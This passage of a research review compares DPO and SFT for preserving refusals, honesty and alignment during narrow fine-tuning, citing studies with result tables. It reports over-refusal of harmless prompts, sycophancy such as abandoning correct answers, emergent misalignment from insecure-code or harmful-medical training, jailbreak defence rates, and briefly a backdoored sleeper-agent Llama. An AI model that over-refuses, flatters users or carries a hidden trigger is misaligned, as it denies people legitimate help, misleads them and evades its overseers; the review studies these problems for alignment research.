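The weight $w$ is hard to choose. DPO pushes the chosen answer up with a weight of at most $\beta$. If $\beta = 0.1$ and $w = 1$, the SFT term pushes at least ten times as hard, and the training is closer to SFT than to DPO. In Cho and colleagues' calculations for a single pair, weights of 0.01 and 0.1 did not fix the problem, 1 worked well, and 10 pulled the model far from the reference. Razin and colleagues got the highest refusal rates with a weight of 0.1 for Llama and 1 for Gemma.

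The term can also reduce general quality. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), adding it roughly halved both reported scores on AlpacaEval 2, from 9.37 to 4.25 and from 16.77 to 8.45. The paper also argues against discarding difficult pairs and reports better results from a training schedule that keeps them. But these scores measure conversational quality, so they do not contradict the finding that filtering protects refusals.

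Another repair, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty only when the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. Cho and colleagues object that this loss, like DPO's, can still reach its minimum by eliminating the rejected answer. Their own method, Bounded-DPO, replaces the rejected answer's probability in the loss with a mixture:

$$p_{\text{mix}}(y_r \mid x) = q\, p_\theta(y_r \mid x) + (1 - q)\, p_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)$$

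The mixture cannot fall below $(1 - q)\, p_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)$, so suppressing the rejected answer can reduce the loss by only a limited amount. For a single pair, if the loss never rises during training, the chosen answer keeps at least a fraction $1 - q$ of its original probability. With $q = 0.5$, a chosen answer that starts at probability 0.4 cannot drop below 0.2. The proof does not cover training on many pairs with shared weights.

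Jian and colleagues instead combine SFT with a DPO loss that penalises pairs whose rejected answer has the larger gradient. A small step is certain to raise the chosen answer's probability when that answer has the larger gradient. They report better results than DPO on reasoning and summarisation but did not test refusals. *ACPO* (2026) treats the two answers asymmetrically in models that process images and text. The chosen answer's reward stayed fairly steady under ACPO but fell markedly under DPO after step 1,000.

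Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) test the effect on safety most directly, in *Suan*. They trained eight base models to follow instructions, then trained them on the PKU-SafeRLHF data with several preference losses. On Gemma-2, DPO clearly lowered the likelihood of the chosen answers. Across the models, DPO still made harmful requests succeed much less often, but it also increased over-refusal and made answers worse. Displacement therefore need not weaken refusals, at least in models with little prior safety training.

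Their own loss, Suan, adds a penalty when either answer's log-probability moves above or below the reference model's. It came close to DPO on harmful requests without the same increase in over-refusal or loss of quality. The comparison somewhat favours Suan because they tuned its settings but used published defaults for the other methods.

### Choosing safer pairs

The evidence favours pairing a refusal with an answer that clearly complies. Two refusals in different words are a risky pair, even if there is a good reason for a reward model to score one higher. Automatic pipelines easily produce such pairs from an already aligned model, because they sample two answers and always label one as preferred. A developer can avoid this by discarding ties, and by taking compliant answers from another model if too few pairs remain.

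Displacement from one acceptable refusal to another does little harm, but a factual question may have only one right answer, so pairs about facts need more care. Razin and colleagues make the same point about mathematics, where almost any displacement is catastrophic. If the two answers differ only in the name of the city, the two names probably have similar unembeddings, and training might raise the probability of a third city. Answers that begin with "No" and "Yes" differ in meaning from the first word, but they bring back the risk of teaching the model to contradict users. The developer can check for both problems by asking new questions, including some in which the user is right.

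## Direct comparisons on refusals, sycophancy and false answers

A developer who adds DPO pairs to narrow fine-tuning assumes that DPO can teach refusals and honesty at least as well as SFT. Researchers have tested this assumption by training models on alignment data without also training them on a narrow task. DPO did not consistently outperform SFT in these comparisons. It greatly improved some models and made others worse.

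### The same chosen answers under both losses

Irpan and colleagues ran the most closely matched comparison, on five Google models from the small Gemma 2 2B to the commercial Gemini 2.5 Flash. They paired each model's answer to a clean prompt with its answer to a misleading version, and compared three ways of training the model to ignore the misleading cue:

- **SFT on fresh answers:** the model imitates the chosen answers.
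- **DPO:** the model trains on the same chosen answers, together with the rejected ones.
- **SFT on older answers:** the model imitates answers that an older model wrote.

SFT on fresh answers and DPO both use on-policy chosen answers, so neither has better examples to learn from. For each method, Irpan and colleagues tried several learning rates and kept the run that best balanced resisting the cue with staying useful.

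Irpan and colleagues tested for sycophancy by adding a user's wrong suggestion to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. The first number in each cell is the percentage of questions on which the model avoided the suggestion. The second is its accuracy on the same exam without suggestions.

| Model | Before training | SFT, older answers | SFT, fresh answers | DPO |
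|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.8 / 52.8 | 61.7 / 61.6 | 72.0 / 60.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 64.0 / 65.3 | 74.0 / 66.0 | 66.1 / 65.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 73.0 / 79.7 | 79.5 / 82.3 | 72.5 / 82.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 70.3 / 77.3 | 80.0 / 78.7 | 71.9 / 77.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 81.4 / 66.4 | 89.2 / 89.1 | 73.0 / 89.6 |

On the smallest model, DPO gained 23 points, compared with 13 for SFT on fresh answers. On the next three models, DPO gained less than 5 points, while SFT on fresh answers gained 10 to 12. DPO made Gemini 2.5 Flash 13 points worse at resisting suggestions, the lowest result of any method. The margin of error is about one point, so chance does not explain these gaps. DPO did little harm to general knowledge, whereas training Gemini to imitate answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo lowered its score on the ordinary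 exam by 24 points.

Irpan and colleagues do not explain why DPO failed on Gemini, but the pairs may be the reason. A model that already resists most suggestions will usually answer correctly with or without the cue. Many of its "rejected" answers are then correct, and DPO trains the model to make them less likely. Irpan and colleagues describe no filter that removes such pairs from the sycophancy data. The table is consistent with this explanation, since DPO's gains mostly shrink as the starting resistance rises, but five models that also differ in size and generation are not enough to confirm it.

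For refusals, Irpan and colleagues did filter the pairs, so every rejected answer was a real failure to refuse. The next table gives the attack success rate, which here means the percentage of disguised harmful requests that the model fulfilled, and then the percentage of harmless but dangerous-looking requests that it answered. Each number is averaged over two test sets.

| Model | Before training | SFT, older answers | SFT, fresh answers | DPO |
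|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 46.8 / 82.5 | Not run | 9.5 / 79.8 | 11.8 / 76.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 57.9 / 83.9 | Not run | 10.5 / 81.3 | 7.6 / 80.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1 / 93.8 | 11.3 / 82.8 | 27.0 / 89.2 | 22.2 / 88.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.0 / 95.1 | 11.8 / 76.6 | 14.7 / 91.2 | 9.9 / 81.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.5 / 93.8 | 12.6 / 85.1 | 5.7 / 75.5 | 5.8 / 73.8 |

With these pairs, DPO did not collapse on any model. It blocked more attacks than SFT on fresh answers for three of the five models and did about equally well on Gemini, but it answered fewer harmless requests on all five. These differences are mostly small, except for a 10-point gap on Gemma 3 27B, and the two harmless test sets contain only 191 requests in total.

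Neither method's training data included examples to discourage over-refusal, and Irpan and colleagues expect that adding some would help. They also tried Negative Preference Optimisation, which trains only on the rejected answers, but could not make it work well even after much tuning.

### Preference data that teaches sycophancy

DPO can also create sycophancy, as it did in OLMo-3-7B, and training narrowly on mathematics can do the same. When Blank and colleagues repeated OLMo's preference training with six other losses, all six increased how often the model abandoned correct answers by at least as much as DPO did, so the problem is not specific to DPO's formula. Across 15 pairs of models used to write the training answers, the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate.

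Preference training does not always have this effect. The official version of Tülu 3, whose DPO data came from many models and a GPT judge, became slightly less sycophantic during DPO. When Blank and colleagues replaced the answers with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, sycophancy more than doubled.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, argue that preference training gets too much of the blame for sycophancy. After each stage of training, they tested OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and another open model, SmolLM3, for three kinds of sycophancy: giving up a correct answer under pressure, agreeing with a user's opinions, and flattering users who ask for personal advice. In all nine combinations of model and test, the sycophancy score after SFT was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average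 of 4.2 points.

Three of those four increases were in OLMo 3, so the two studies agree on the direction for that model, but they disagree about the size. Blank and colleagues measured a 20-point rise, while Yang, Zehr and colleagues found a rise from only 60.5% to 63.8% on the test of giving up correct answers. Their test used mathematical and medical questions with up to four increasingly forceful objections, and it already made the model give way so often that there was less room for an increase. They also compared training stages that used different data, so their results cannot show which loss teaches more sycophancy from the same answers.

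DPO pairs meant to reduce sycophancy can avoid teaching a model to contradict everyone by including cases where the user is right. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes 1,000 DPO pairs built from trivia questions, with the user's opinion correct in half of them. SFT data would need the same balance.

### Over-refusal

Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, show that SFT can quickly teach a model to refuse everything. They trained five models that handle Arabic and tested them on 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful prompts. When the training data contained only refusals, Llama-3-8B went from refusing 10% of the harmless prompts to refusing all of them within ten training steps, or 320 examples. Two other models reached 100% as quickly, and the remaining two passed 80% within 30 steps.

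This matters to a developer whose alignment set consists of a few hundred refusals. Mixed fine-tuning offers some protection because the task data train the model to answer. But task data from one narrow field may not teach it to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous.

Adding ordinary helpful answers to the refusals prevented the collapse. Zbib and colleagues tried several mixtures for each model. Among the mixtures that led the model to refuse at least 90% of harmful prompts, they chose the one that led it to refuse the fewest harmless prompts. Refusals made up only 5% of the chosen mixture for four models and 20% for the fifth, Fanar. They then trained these models with DPO, using 10,000 pairs favouring a refusal over a harmful answer and 10,000 favouring a helpful answer over an unnecessary refusal. Each cell shows the percentage of harmless prompts refused, then the percentage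 of harmful prompts refused.

| Model | Before training | After mixed SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 19.4 / 86.2 | 16.5 / 92.3 | 16.3 / 88.1 |
| Fanar-1-9B | 28.8 / 74.7 | 14.0 / 90.0 | No comparable run |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.6 / 79.6 | 22.0 / 92.8 | 31.3 / 96.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.5 / 71.1 | 22.6 / 92.8 | 17.9 / 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3 / 69.9 | 18.6 / 92.4 | 13.7 / 89.5 |

DPO made ALLaM and the two Qwen models refuse less often in general, but made Llama refuse more often. None of the four models improved on both measures.

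The Llama result is surprising because half of the DPO pairs were meant to teach the model not to refuse harmless requests. Those pairs seem to have had little effect. When Zbib and colleagues replaced them with pairs of two helpful answers, Llama's harmless refusal rate fell from 31.3% to 28.3%, and the other three models' rates changed by no more than about one percentage point. DPO could also be erratic. Two Llama runs on the same data in different orders refused 29.5% and 74.8% of harmless prompts.

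The comparison between the losses was uneven. DPO started from the SFT models, and Zbib and colleagues tried many SFT mixtures but only one β (0.1) and one learning rate for DPO. They also chose the SFT mixtures by their scores on the test prompts, although repeat runs gave similar results. *Scaling Arabic Safety Alignment by Regime Discovery*, an earlier abstract, had also credited the order of the SFT examples, but Zbib and colleagues found no benefit from it in the full paper.

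A lower refusal rate on harmful prompts also somewhat overstates the danger. Of 44 responses that did not effectively refuse a harmful prompt, people judged 25 to be harmful. The other 19 were partial refusals, confused answers or safe changes of subject.

### How the choice of pairs affects over-refusal

Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, found that the same model could become moderately or extremely over-cautious depending on how they made its DPO pairs. They first used SFT to train Mistral-7B-Instruct to reason about written safety policies before answering, using examples from AIDSAFE, a procedure in which language models draft, criticise and edit the reasoning. They then made DPO pairs from 3,000 further prompts in two ways.

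The standard way to build preference pairs was to sample several answers from the SFT model, score them with a safety classifier, and take the safest as the chosen answer and the least safe as the rejected one. Because the model was already well trained, both answers usually followed the policies, and a judge model scored them nearly the same. The alternative was to add a misleading belief to the prompt when generating the rejected answer, so that its reasoning was flawed.

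After DPO on the sampled pairs, the model gave safe responses 100% of the time, but it refused almost half of the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. Its over-refusal accuracy, the percentage of such prompts it does not refuse, was 51.82%, down from 91.84% for the SFT model. DPO with the misled answers lowered that score to 80.67% and raised the rate of safe responses to real users' unsafe prompts from 85.95% to 94.22%. Resistance to jailbreaks hardly changed, from 94.04% to 94.91%.

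Kumarage and colleagues describe the result with sampled pairs as severe overfitting. The selection rule may explain why refusals increased. If two answers are both safe, the one that a safety classifier scores as safer is probably just more cautious, and DPO can exaggerate a small difference well beyond anything in the data. Razin and colleagues also trained on pairs of similar refusals, but they used a general reward model as the judge, and their models refused less. Near-identical pairs can evidently push refusals in either direction, possibly depending on how the judge model scores answers.

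The choice of prompts and the learning rate for DPO could have made the over-refusal worse. The prompts came from BeaverTails, a collection built around harmful questions, whereas half of the SFT data was general. The learning rate was $5 \times 10^{-5}$, a hundred times the usual rate for training a whole model, although LoRA adapters generally tolerate higher rates. Kumarage and colleagues did not continue SFT on the new chosen answers, so they cannot separate the effect of DPO from that of extra safety training.

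In their SFT experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct initially gave safe responses to 95.5% of real users' unsafe prompts. After SFT on safe answers without reasoning from a public dataset, that rate fell to 59.4% and the model's score on part of MMLU fell from 75.8% to 55.7%. After SFT on AIDSAFE's answers instead, the safe response rate was 96.5%, but the MMLU score still fell to 60.5%. A developer can therefore weaken an aligned model by training it to imitate safe answers from another source.

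### Invented code

Code completion gives the clearest case against DPO. Programming tools often use a small model to fill a gap between two pieces of code, and the model may use a function or library that does not exist. To reduce these errors, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, made about 100,000 pairs of answers. The chosen answer was a developer's real code, and the rejected answer was a plausible fake from a stronger model. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder in three ways: with SFT on the chosen answers, with DPO, and with ORPO, the preference method that includes an SFT term.

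The table shows how often the models reproduced the developer's code exactly. Delulu tests resistance to invented code, and the other two tests measure ordinary completion.

| Test | Model size | Before training | SFT | ORPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delulu | 3B | 45.9% | 58.7% | 59.7% | 13.3% |
| Delulu | 7B | 42.9% | 61.7% | 62.4% | 24.2% |
| Calls to libraries | 3B | 50.3% | 69.0% | 66.8% | 25.5% |
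| Calls to libraries | 7B | 53.9% | 72.6% | 71.0% | 38.1% |
| Several lines of Python | 3B | 27.1% | 11.0% | 9.3% | 19.5% |
| Several lines of Python | 7B | 16.1% | 22.9% | 23.7% | 3.4% |

On Delulu, SFT scored within about one point of ORPO, the best contrastive method, while DPO scored far below the models before fine-tuning. DPO did better than SFT in only one comparison, which tested the smaller model's ability to write several lines. SFT greatly reduced that ability, which Erfanian and colleagues attribute to the short answers in the training data, and DPO reduced it less.

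Erfanian and colleagues give two reasons for the overall result. They think the chosen answers already carried most of the useful information because the examples were well selected. They also argue that DPO does not teach a model where to stop, because its loss can fall when the model moves towards any completion that differs from the rejected one, including one that runs past the end of the gap.

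Their own measurements suggest that overrunning is only part of the problem. When they cut each answer to the same number of lines as the developer's code, DPO's score on Delulu rose from 13.3% to only 16.9% for the smaller model, and from 24.2% to 25.8% for the larger one. Cutting whole lines does not remove extra text within a line, so the true effect of overrunning may be larger. But the DPO models' trimmed answers were less similar to the developer's code than those of the untrained models, which suggests that DPO damaged the content as well.

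Likelihood displacement could explain both faults. The fake completions often differed from the real ones by a single name, so much of the gradient for the shared text cancels, and little in the DPO loss keeps the real completion probable. ORPO, which succeeded with the same pairs, has an SFT term that keeps it probable. Poor hyperparameters are another possible cause, since Erfanian and colleagues report no β and no separate tuning for DPO. If they used their SFT learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, it was ten times the usual rate for DPO.

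### Why the results differ

How well DPO compares with SFT depends largely on whether the rejected answers were real failures. DPO performed about as well as SFT when Irpan and colleagues trained only on requests that the model had wrongly fulfilled. It did badly on Gemini's sycophancy, where many rejected answers were probably correct, and it caused extreme over-refusal when Kumarage and colleagues used pairs in which both the preferred and the rejected answer were safe.

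Real failures are not enough, though, because every rejected completion in the code study was wrong. The number of acceptable answers also seems to matter. A model can word a refusal in hundreds of ways, so probability that leaves one refusal can move to another. But a gap in a program may have only one correct completion, so almost any movement away from it is an error. Factual questions are closer to code, so developers have more reason to keep an SFT term on the chosen answers when the pairs are about honesty.

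Poor hyperparameter tuning probably explains some of the failures but not all, since Irpan and colleagues tried several learning rates and DPO still made Gemini more sycophantic. When both methods were trained on the same chosen answers, SFT reduced sycophancy more than DPO did on four of their five models and preserved more harmless answers on all five. If DPO protects alignment better during narrow fine-tuning, this is unlikely to be because it trains models better in general.

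## Training on a narrow task and alignment pairs together

The comparisons on refusals and sycophancy used only alignment data. A developer who fine-tunes a model for a narrow task must also train it on task data, which may work against the alignment data. Two studies tested DPO in this setting. In July 2025 Ariana Azarbal and colleagues posted *Selective Generalization*, which compares DPO with six other methods. In June 2026 Kolář used DPO to protect a small model's alignment while it learned to write insecure code.

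There is a theoretical reason to use both losses in the same run. Fine-tuning an aligned model usually means preference training first and task training second, and Fernando and colleagues proved that this order can leave a permanent gap. They analysed a simplified model and constructed preference pairs and task data for which the final weights $\hat\theta$ satisfy, on average,

$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{DPO}(\hat\theta) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{CE}(\hat\theta) - \min_\theta\big[\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{DPO}(\theta) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{CE}(\theta)\big] \geq c > 0,$$

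where $c$ does not shrink however long the two stages last. The second stage moves the weights towards the optimum of its own loss and ignores the first, even when some other set of weights would do well on both. The proof shows that such data exist, not that they are common. In experiments with Llama-3-8B, alternating between the losses beat training in sequence by up to 3% on the MMLU exam and by up to 31% in win rate on preference data.

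### Seven ways to protect alignment

Azarbal and colleagues wanted a model to learn everything useful in a dataset without picking up bad habits that the data might also encourage, which they call selective generalisation. One of them, Jorio Cocola, had earlier fine-tuned a model on risky economic decisions and found that it came to prefer media promoting conspiracy theories, which were not in the data. A reader objected that the data also rewarded risk-taking in general, so a preference for contrarian media was less surprising than it sounded.

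They score a trained model on three things: how well it does the task, how far its new skill carries over to related problems, and how well it behaves outside the task. To keep the problem realistic, they limited the alignment data to less than a quarter of the training data and left many situations uncovered. They then compared these methods:

| Method | What it does during task training |
|---|---|
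| Mixed fine-tuning, with or without up-weighting | Also trains on the chosen answers with cross-entropy |
| KL penalty | Penalises changes in the model's output distribution on the alignment data |
| Representation constraint | Penalises changes in the internal activations on the alignment data, at every layer |
| Gradient projection | Removes the part of each task update that lies along the alignment gradient |
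| DPO | Also trains on pairs of chosen and rejected answers |
| O-LoRA | Trains one adapter per dataset and penalises overlap between them |
| Safe LoRA | Projects the adapter's changes onto the difference between the weights of the aligned and base models |

The formula for DPO in *Selective Generalization* adds the DPO loss to the task loss with a weight of 1. The weight seems to have varied in practice, because the names of model files that the team apparently uploaded to Hugging Face suggest a weight of 2 and a $\beta$ of 0.2 in some runs of the mathematics experiment.

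Gradient projection leaves the loss alone and changes the task update itself. If $g_T$ and $g_A$ are the gradients on the task and alignment data, the update uses

$$g_T^{\perp} = g_T - \frac{g_T \cdot g_A}{\lVert g_A \rVert^2}\, g_A.$$

With $g_T = (3, 4)$ and $g_A = (1, 0)$, the result is $(0, 4)$. A small step in that direction leaves the loss on the alignment data almost unchanged. Like SFT, the method needs only the chosen answers, but it uses them to limit what training on the task can change, instead of training the model to reproduce them.

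### The trade-off between task and alignment

Almost any of these methods can preserve alignment if the developer weights the method so heavily that the model barely learns the task. Azarbal and colleagues therefore plotted task performance against general alignment. Each method traces a curve on this plot as its weight changes. The best models form the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other model beats them on one score without scoring lower on the other.

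One result per method is not enough to compare them, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose mixed fine-tuning scores 95% on the task and 55% on alignment with a low weight on the alignment data, and 75% and 85% with a high weight. A DPO run that scores 88% and 80% is better than each of these results on one measure and worse on the other. But if a medium weight gives 85% and 70%, the DPO run beats it on both, and the developer has a reason to prefer DPO.

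The simplest way to trade some task performance for alignment is to train for less time, which needs no alignment data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models master the task before they become broadly misaligned. Stopping early avoided the misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. Lowering the learning rate, which suits developers who cannot save intermediate versions of a model, removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance. The learning-rate schedules that Zhang and colleagues tried had no such clear benefit. *Selective Generalization* tested seven methods, but early stopping was not among them, so it is unclear how much of DPO's benefit a shorter run would have provided.

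### Harmful medical advice

In the first experiment, Azarbal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, a dataset known to cause emergent misalignment. They wanted the model to give bad medical advice but behave well everywhere else. This clearly tests whether a behaviour can be confined to one subject, though nobody would want to deploy such a model. Their more realistic example is a model that manages workers. It might need to seek some power in that role, but doing so elsewhere would be dangerous.

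The alignment data were about 300 samples from a "helpful, honest and harmless" (HHH) preference dataset. Betley's broad questions tested general alignment. Eight rephrased medical questions tested task performance, measured by how often the answers were harmful. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, scored every answer from 0 to 100.

An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 80, because the original Qwen3-8B never scored lower than that. This is much stricter than Betley's cutoff of 30, so "misaligned" here could include careless or slightly unpleasant answers as well as malicious ones.

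Mixed fine-tuning, which adds the HHH answers to the task data, slightly lowered general alignment compared with training on the task data alone. Giving those answers more weight raised general alignment, but the model then learned less of the task. The KL penalty and DPO gave the best trade-offs of all the methods. O-LoRA did so badly that Azarbal and colleagues left it off the plots. Safe LoRA did worse than the remaining methods, although a developer can apply it after training. Results varied little between repeated runs, so the ranking is probably not due to luck.

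This is the most direct evidence that DPO can protect alignment better than SFT during narrow fine-tuning. Azarbal and colleagues equalised the total number of samples across methods, which matters because each DPO pair contains two answers and the extra text alone might have helped. If they counted each answer as a sample, DPO had about half as many prompts as the other methods.

The dataset also favoured DPO because some of its chosen answers were good only compared with the rejected ones, which made them poor examples for SFT to imitate. The HHH set also had only 221 unique samples. When Azarbal and colleagues mixed in more varied safety data instead, mixed fine-tuning preserved alignment better. SFT on 300 carefully written answers might therefore have come closer to DPO. Azarbal and colleagues agreed with a reader that the experiment would be worth repeating with answers sampled from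 the original model.

The KL penalty, which uses no rejected answers, did about as well as DPO, so the result doesn't show that the contrast between answers was what helped. The task was also itself a form of misalignment, so learning it conflicted with preserving alignment more than it would for a developer with clean task data.

### Sycophancy from correct mathematics

The task data in the second experiment contained no wrong or harmful answers. Azarbal and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples the user asked for the answer, and in others the user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and asked the model to confirm it. For example, a user might say that the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18 is 6, and the model would agree.

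The training improved the model's mathematics, including on remainders, which did not appear in the training data but are a step in computing common divisors. It also made the model sycophantic. To measure this, Azarbal and colleagues checked that the model answered a plain question correctly, then counted how often it confirmed a wrong answer from a user. The rate rose for common divisors, other mathematics, capital cities and medical advice, and it rose more for other mathematics than for capitals or medicine.

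Their alignment data were answers correcting users about capital cities, much like the Sydney example. With these data, the KL penalty and the representation constraint both looked promising, and gradient projection had the best position on the plot. They did not name DPO as promising in this experiment, although the uploaded model files show that they trained DPO models for it with several random seeds. Safe LoRA again did poorly. They suspect that the difference between the aligned and base models captures refusals but not resistance to sycophancy, a resistance that the original preference training may even have weakened.

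These rankings are much less certain than the medical ones. The 95% confidence intervals were wide even with six seeds per method, and models trained on the task data alone also varied a lot. Gradient projection has no weight to adjust, so it appears on the plot as a single point rather than a curve. A lucky set of seeds could have put it first.

The alignment data may also have been too easy to fit. Every mathematical claim in the training data was correct, and every claim about a capital was wrong. A model could therefore fit both datasets by agreeing with users about mathematics and contradicting them about geography, without checking whether any claim was true. DPO would not prevent this, because such a model would rank the chosen answer above the rejected one in every pair. The data would have to include wrong claims about mathematics to rule this out.

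### How far the protection reaches

Azarbal and colleagues found this limit when they tried alignment data on more distant subjects. Only examples about common divisors reduced sycophancy about common divisors. From this and their other experiments, they observed informally that a method's success depends partly on the semantic distance between the alignment data and the behaviour it should protect, meaning how far apart their subjects are. They did not measure this distance or report it separately for each method.

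They also studied coverage in a toy experiment. They taught the small Gemma model to name a colour when given a point on a plane and a word. The correct colour depended on the point's position and the kind of word, and the model learned this rule perfectly. They then changed the rule for words about positive emotions, such as "happy", and fine-tuned the model on nine of these words. It learned the new rule, but its accuracy on every other kind of word fell to zero.

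Adding examples with one word from another category mostly taught the model that word. With "pizza" in the data, it could name the right colours for "pizza" and still fail on "burger". Using five words from the same category worked better. For foods, animals, objects and actions, accuracy also recovered on categories that were not in the data. Words for negative emotions helped least and random strings helped most, with a single string restoring much of the lost accuracy.

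The results for emotions and random strings suggest that distance from the task data matters too. Words like "sad" are close to the words whose rule had changed, so the model may have trouble separating the old rule for "sad" from the new rule for "happy". *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) similarly proposes that a model's original safety training is easier to destroy when the new task data resemble it. But the random strings had followed a different colour rule from the beginning, so distance alone may not explain their advantage. The toy experiment also used ordinary fine-tuning throughout, so it doesn't show whether DPO would have spread the recovery further.

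DPO pairs can carry over to some new situations. *Safety Is Not Universal* (2026) describes DPO training on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, with the model's own jailbroken answers as the rejected ones and refusals from Google's Gemini as the chosen ones. Each test left one kind of prompt out of the training data:

| Left out of training | Defence rate before | Defence rate after |
|---|---|---|
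| Prompts about Native Americans | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Jailbreaks that use logical rationalisation | 0.06 | 0.39 |

Training closed about 60% of the gap to a perfect score for the unfamiliar group, but only about 35% for the unfamiliar jailbreak. Pairs about one group evidently protect other groups better than pairs about one kind of argument protect against other kinds. However, all the chosen answers were refusals, and a model that refused everything would also score well on this measure. The model also didn't have to learn a narrow task at the same time.

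A developer with a limited budget can try to choose examples that cover more. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) describes a way to do this with two models, one aligned and one already misaligned by training on a different dataset. The method scores each candidate answer by how much less likely it is under the misaligned model than under the aligned one, and adds the answers with the largest differences to the task data. It excludes refusals, identified by words such as "sorry" near the beginning. The same calculation could help a developer select pairs for DPO, because a large difference marks an answer that misalignment would make less likely.

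Public safety datasets may not cover everything in a model's original alignment data. *GR-SAP* (2026) compared several of them with the data used to align OLMo 2, an open model whose training data are public. On MAUVE, a similarity measure from 0 to 1, the public datasets averaged 0.293 for prompts and 0.244 for answers. Having the model generate its own safety examples, and revising some of the answers, preserved safety during fine-tuning about as well as using the original data. Most developers do not have the original data for the model they are fine-tuning, so self-generated examples are a practical source of chosen answers.

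### Pairs from the model's own mistakes

Kolář deals with coverage through self-review, which turns the model's own bad answers into rejected answers during training. The procedure keeps every bad answer found so far. If fine-tuning begins to cause problems in a new area, new pairs can cover that area, provided the review includes questions about it.

With $T$ for the task data and $m$ for the margin, the training loss is:

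$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE}(T) - 0.1\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)}\left[\log \sigma(m)\right]$$

Kolář's printed formula omits the minus sign before the DPO term. Minimising it as printed would train the model to prefer the unethical answers, so the error is presumably in the paper and not in the code. Kolář gives no value for $\beta$. If it was 0.1, each pair began with a fortieth of the weight implied by the file names from the mathematics experiment in *Selective Generalization*.

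The task was to write insecure code, as in Betley's original experiment. The model was Qwen3-4B, which has half as many parameters as the Qwen model trained on medical advice. After every ten training steps, Kolář asked the model 24 harmless questions 100 times each. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters scored the answers for alignment and coherence, and Kolář averaged the alignment scores of the answers that scored above 30 for coherence. The table gives the averages at the end of training, over five runs per method.

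| Protection during fine-tuning | Alignment score |
|---|---|
| Self-review with DPO | 91 ± 0.7 |
| Representation engineering (steering internal activations) | 90 ± 0.8 |
| Inoculation prompting (presenting the bad behaviour as acceptable in the prompt) | 88 ± 0.2 |
| Constitutional AI (revising answers to fit written principles) | 87 ± 2.0 |
| Honest confessions (training the model to admit misbehaviour) | 86 ± 1.5 |
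| None | 85 ± 2.1 |

With DPO, the alignment score did not fall during fine-tuning, and the model learned to write insecure code as accurately as it did without protection. Kolář did not see the trade-off that appeared with the medical data. DPO's six-point lead over the unprotected model is too large to be chance if the ± values are standard deviations over the five runs, but its one-point lead over representation engineering is not convincing.

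The effect of a six-point difference on users is harder to judge, because it could come from a few terrible answers or many slightly worse ones. If good answers score 91 and malicious ones 11, an average of 85 means that 7.5% of the answers are malicious. But Kolář read some of the lower-scoring answers and found that the judge gave 85 or 90 to answers it merely disagreed with, even when nothing was wrong with them. The chosen answers in the DPO pairs all came from a prompt to behave ethically, so DPO could have raised the average by making ordinary answers sound more principled, whether or not it prevented any malicious ones.

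Another experiment with insecure code suggests there was little misalignment to prevent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that a model's average alignment score fell from 94 to between 86 and 89 after training on insecure code, with only about 2–5% of its answers misaligned. Training on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes lowered the average at least as much, to between 77 and 85, although Betley and colleagues had used such data as a harmless control. The judge and model may differ from those in Kolář's experiment, so the percentages do not transfer directly. Still, the average can clearly fall several points while nearly all the answers are acceptable.

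Small models may also be poor subjects for this experiment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, concentrated in those with more than 200 billion parameters. Qwen3-4B is about a fiftieth of that size. This concern applies less to the medical experiment, because Azarbal and colleagues did reproduce emergent misalignment in their eight-billion-parameter model, using data that trigger it more strongly than insecure code does. Neither study shows whether DPO would limit the much stronger effect in a large model.

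Kolář also tried SFT alone, without the rejected answers, and reports that it was "not successful". The paper gives no scores for this test and does not describe the setup, so SFT might have done nothing or fallen just short of DPO. Kolář argues that negative examples matter because misaligned models occupy a very small region of the possible weights, which training can easily avoid once it has found such examples, but the paper does not test this idea.

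Kolář also took models from different stages of the unprotected run and continued training them with self-review and DPO. Every one returned to its original level of alignment. The damage was mild, so badly misaligned models may not recover in the same way. Kolář ran the recovery on a "reference set" of questions and does not explain how it relates to the 24 test questions. If the two sets overlap, the models may have trained on some of the test questions.

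For the sleeper agent, made from Llama 3 8B, DPO also restored good behaviour once the trigger had exposed the unethical answers.

### Misbehaviour that ordinary questions miss

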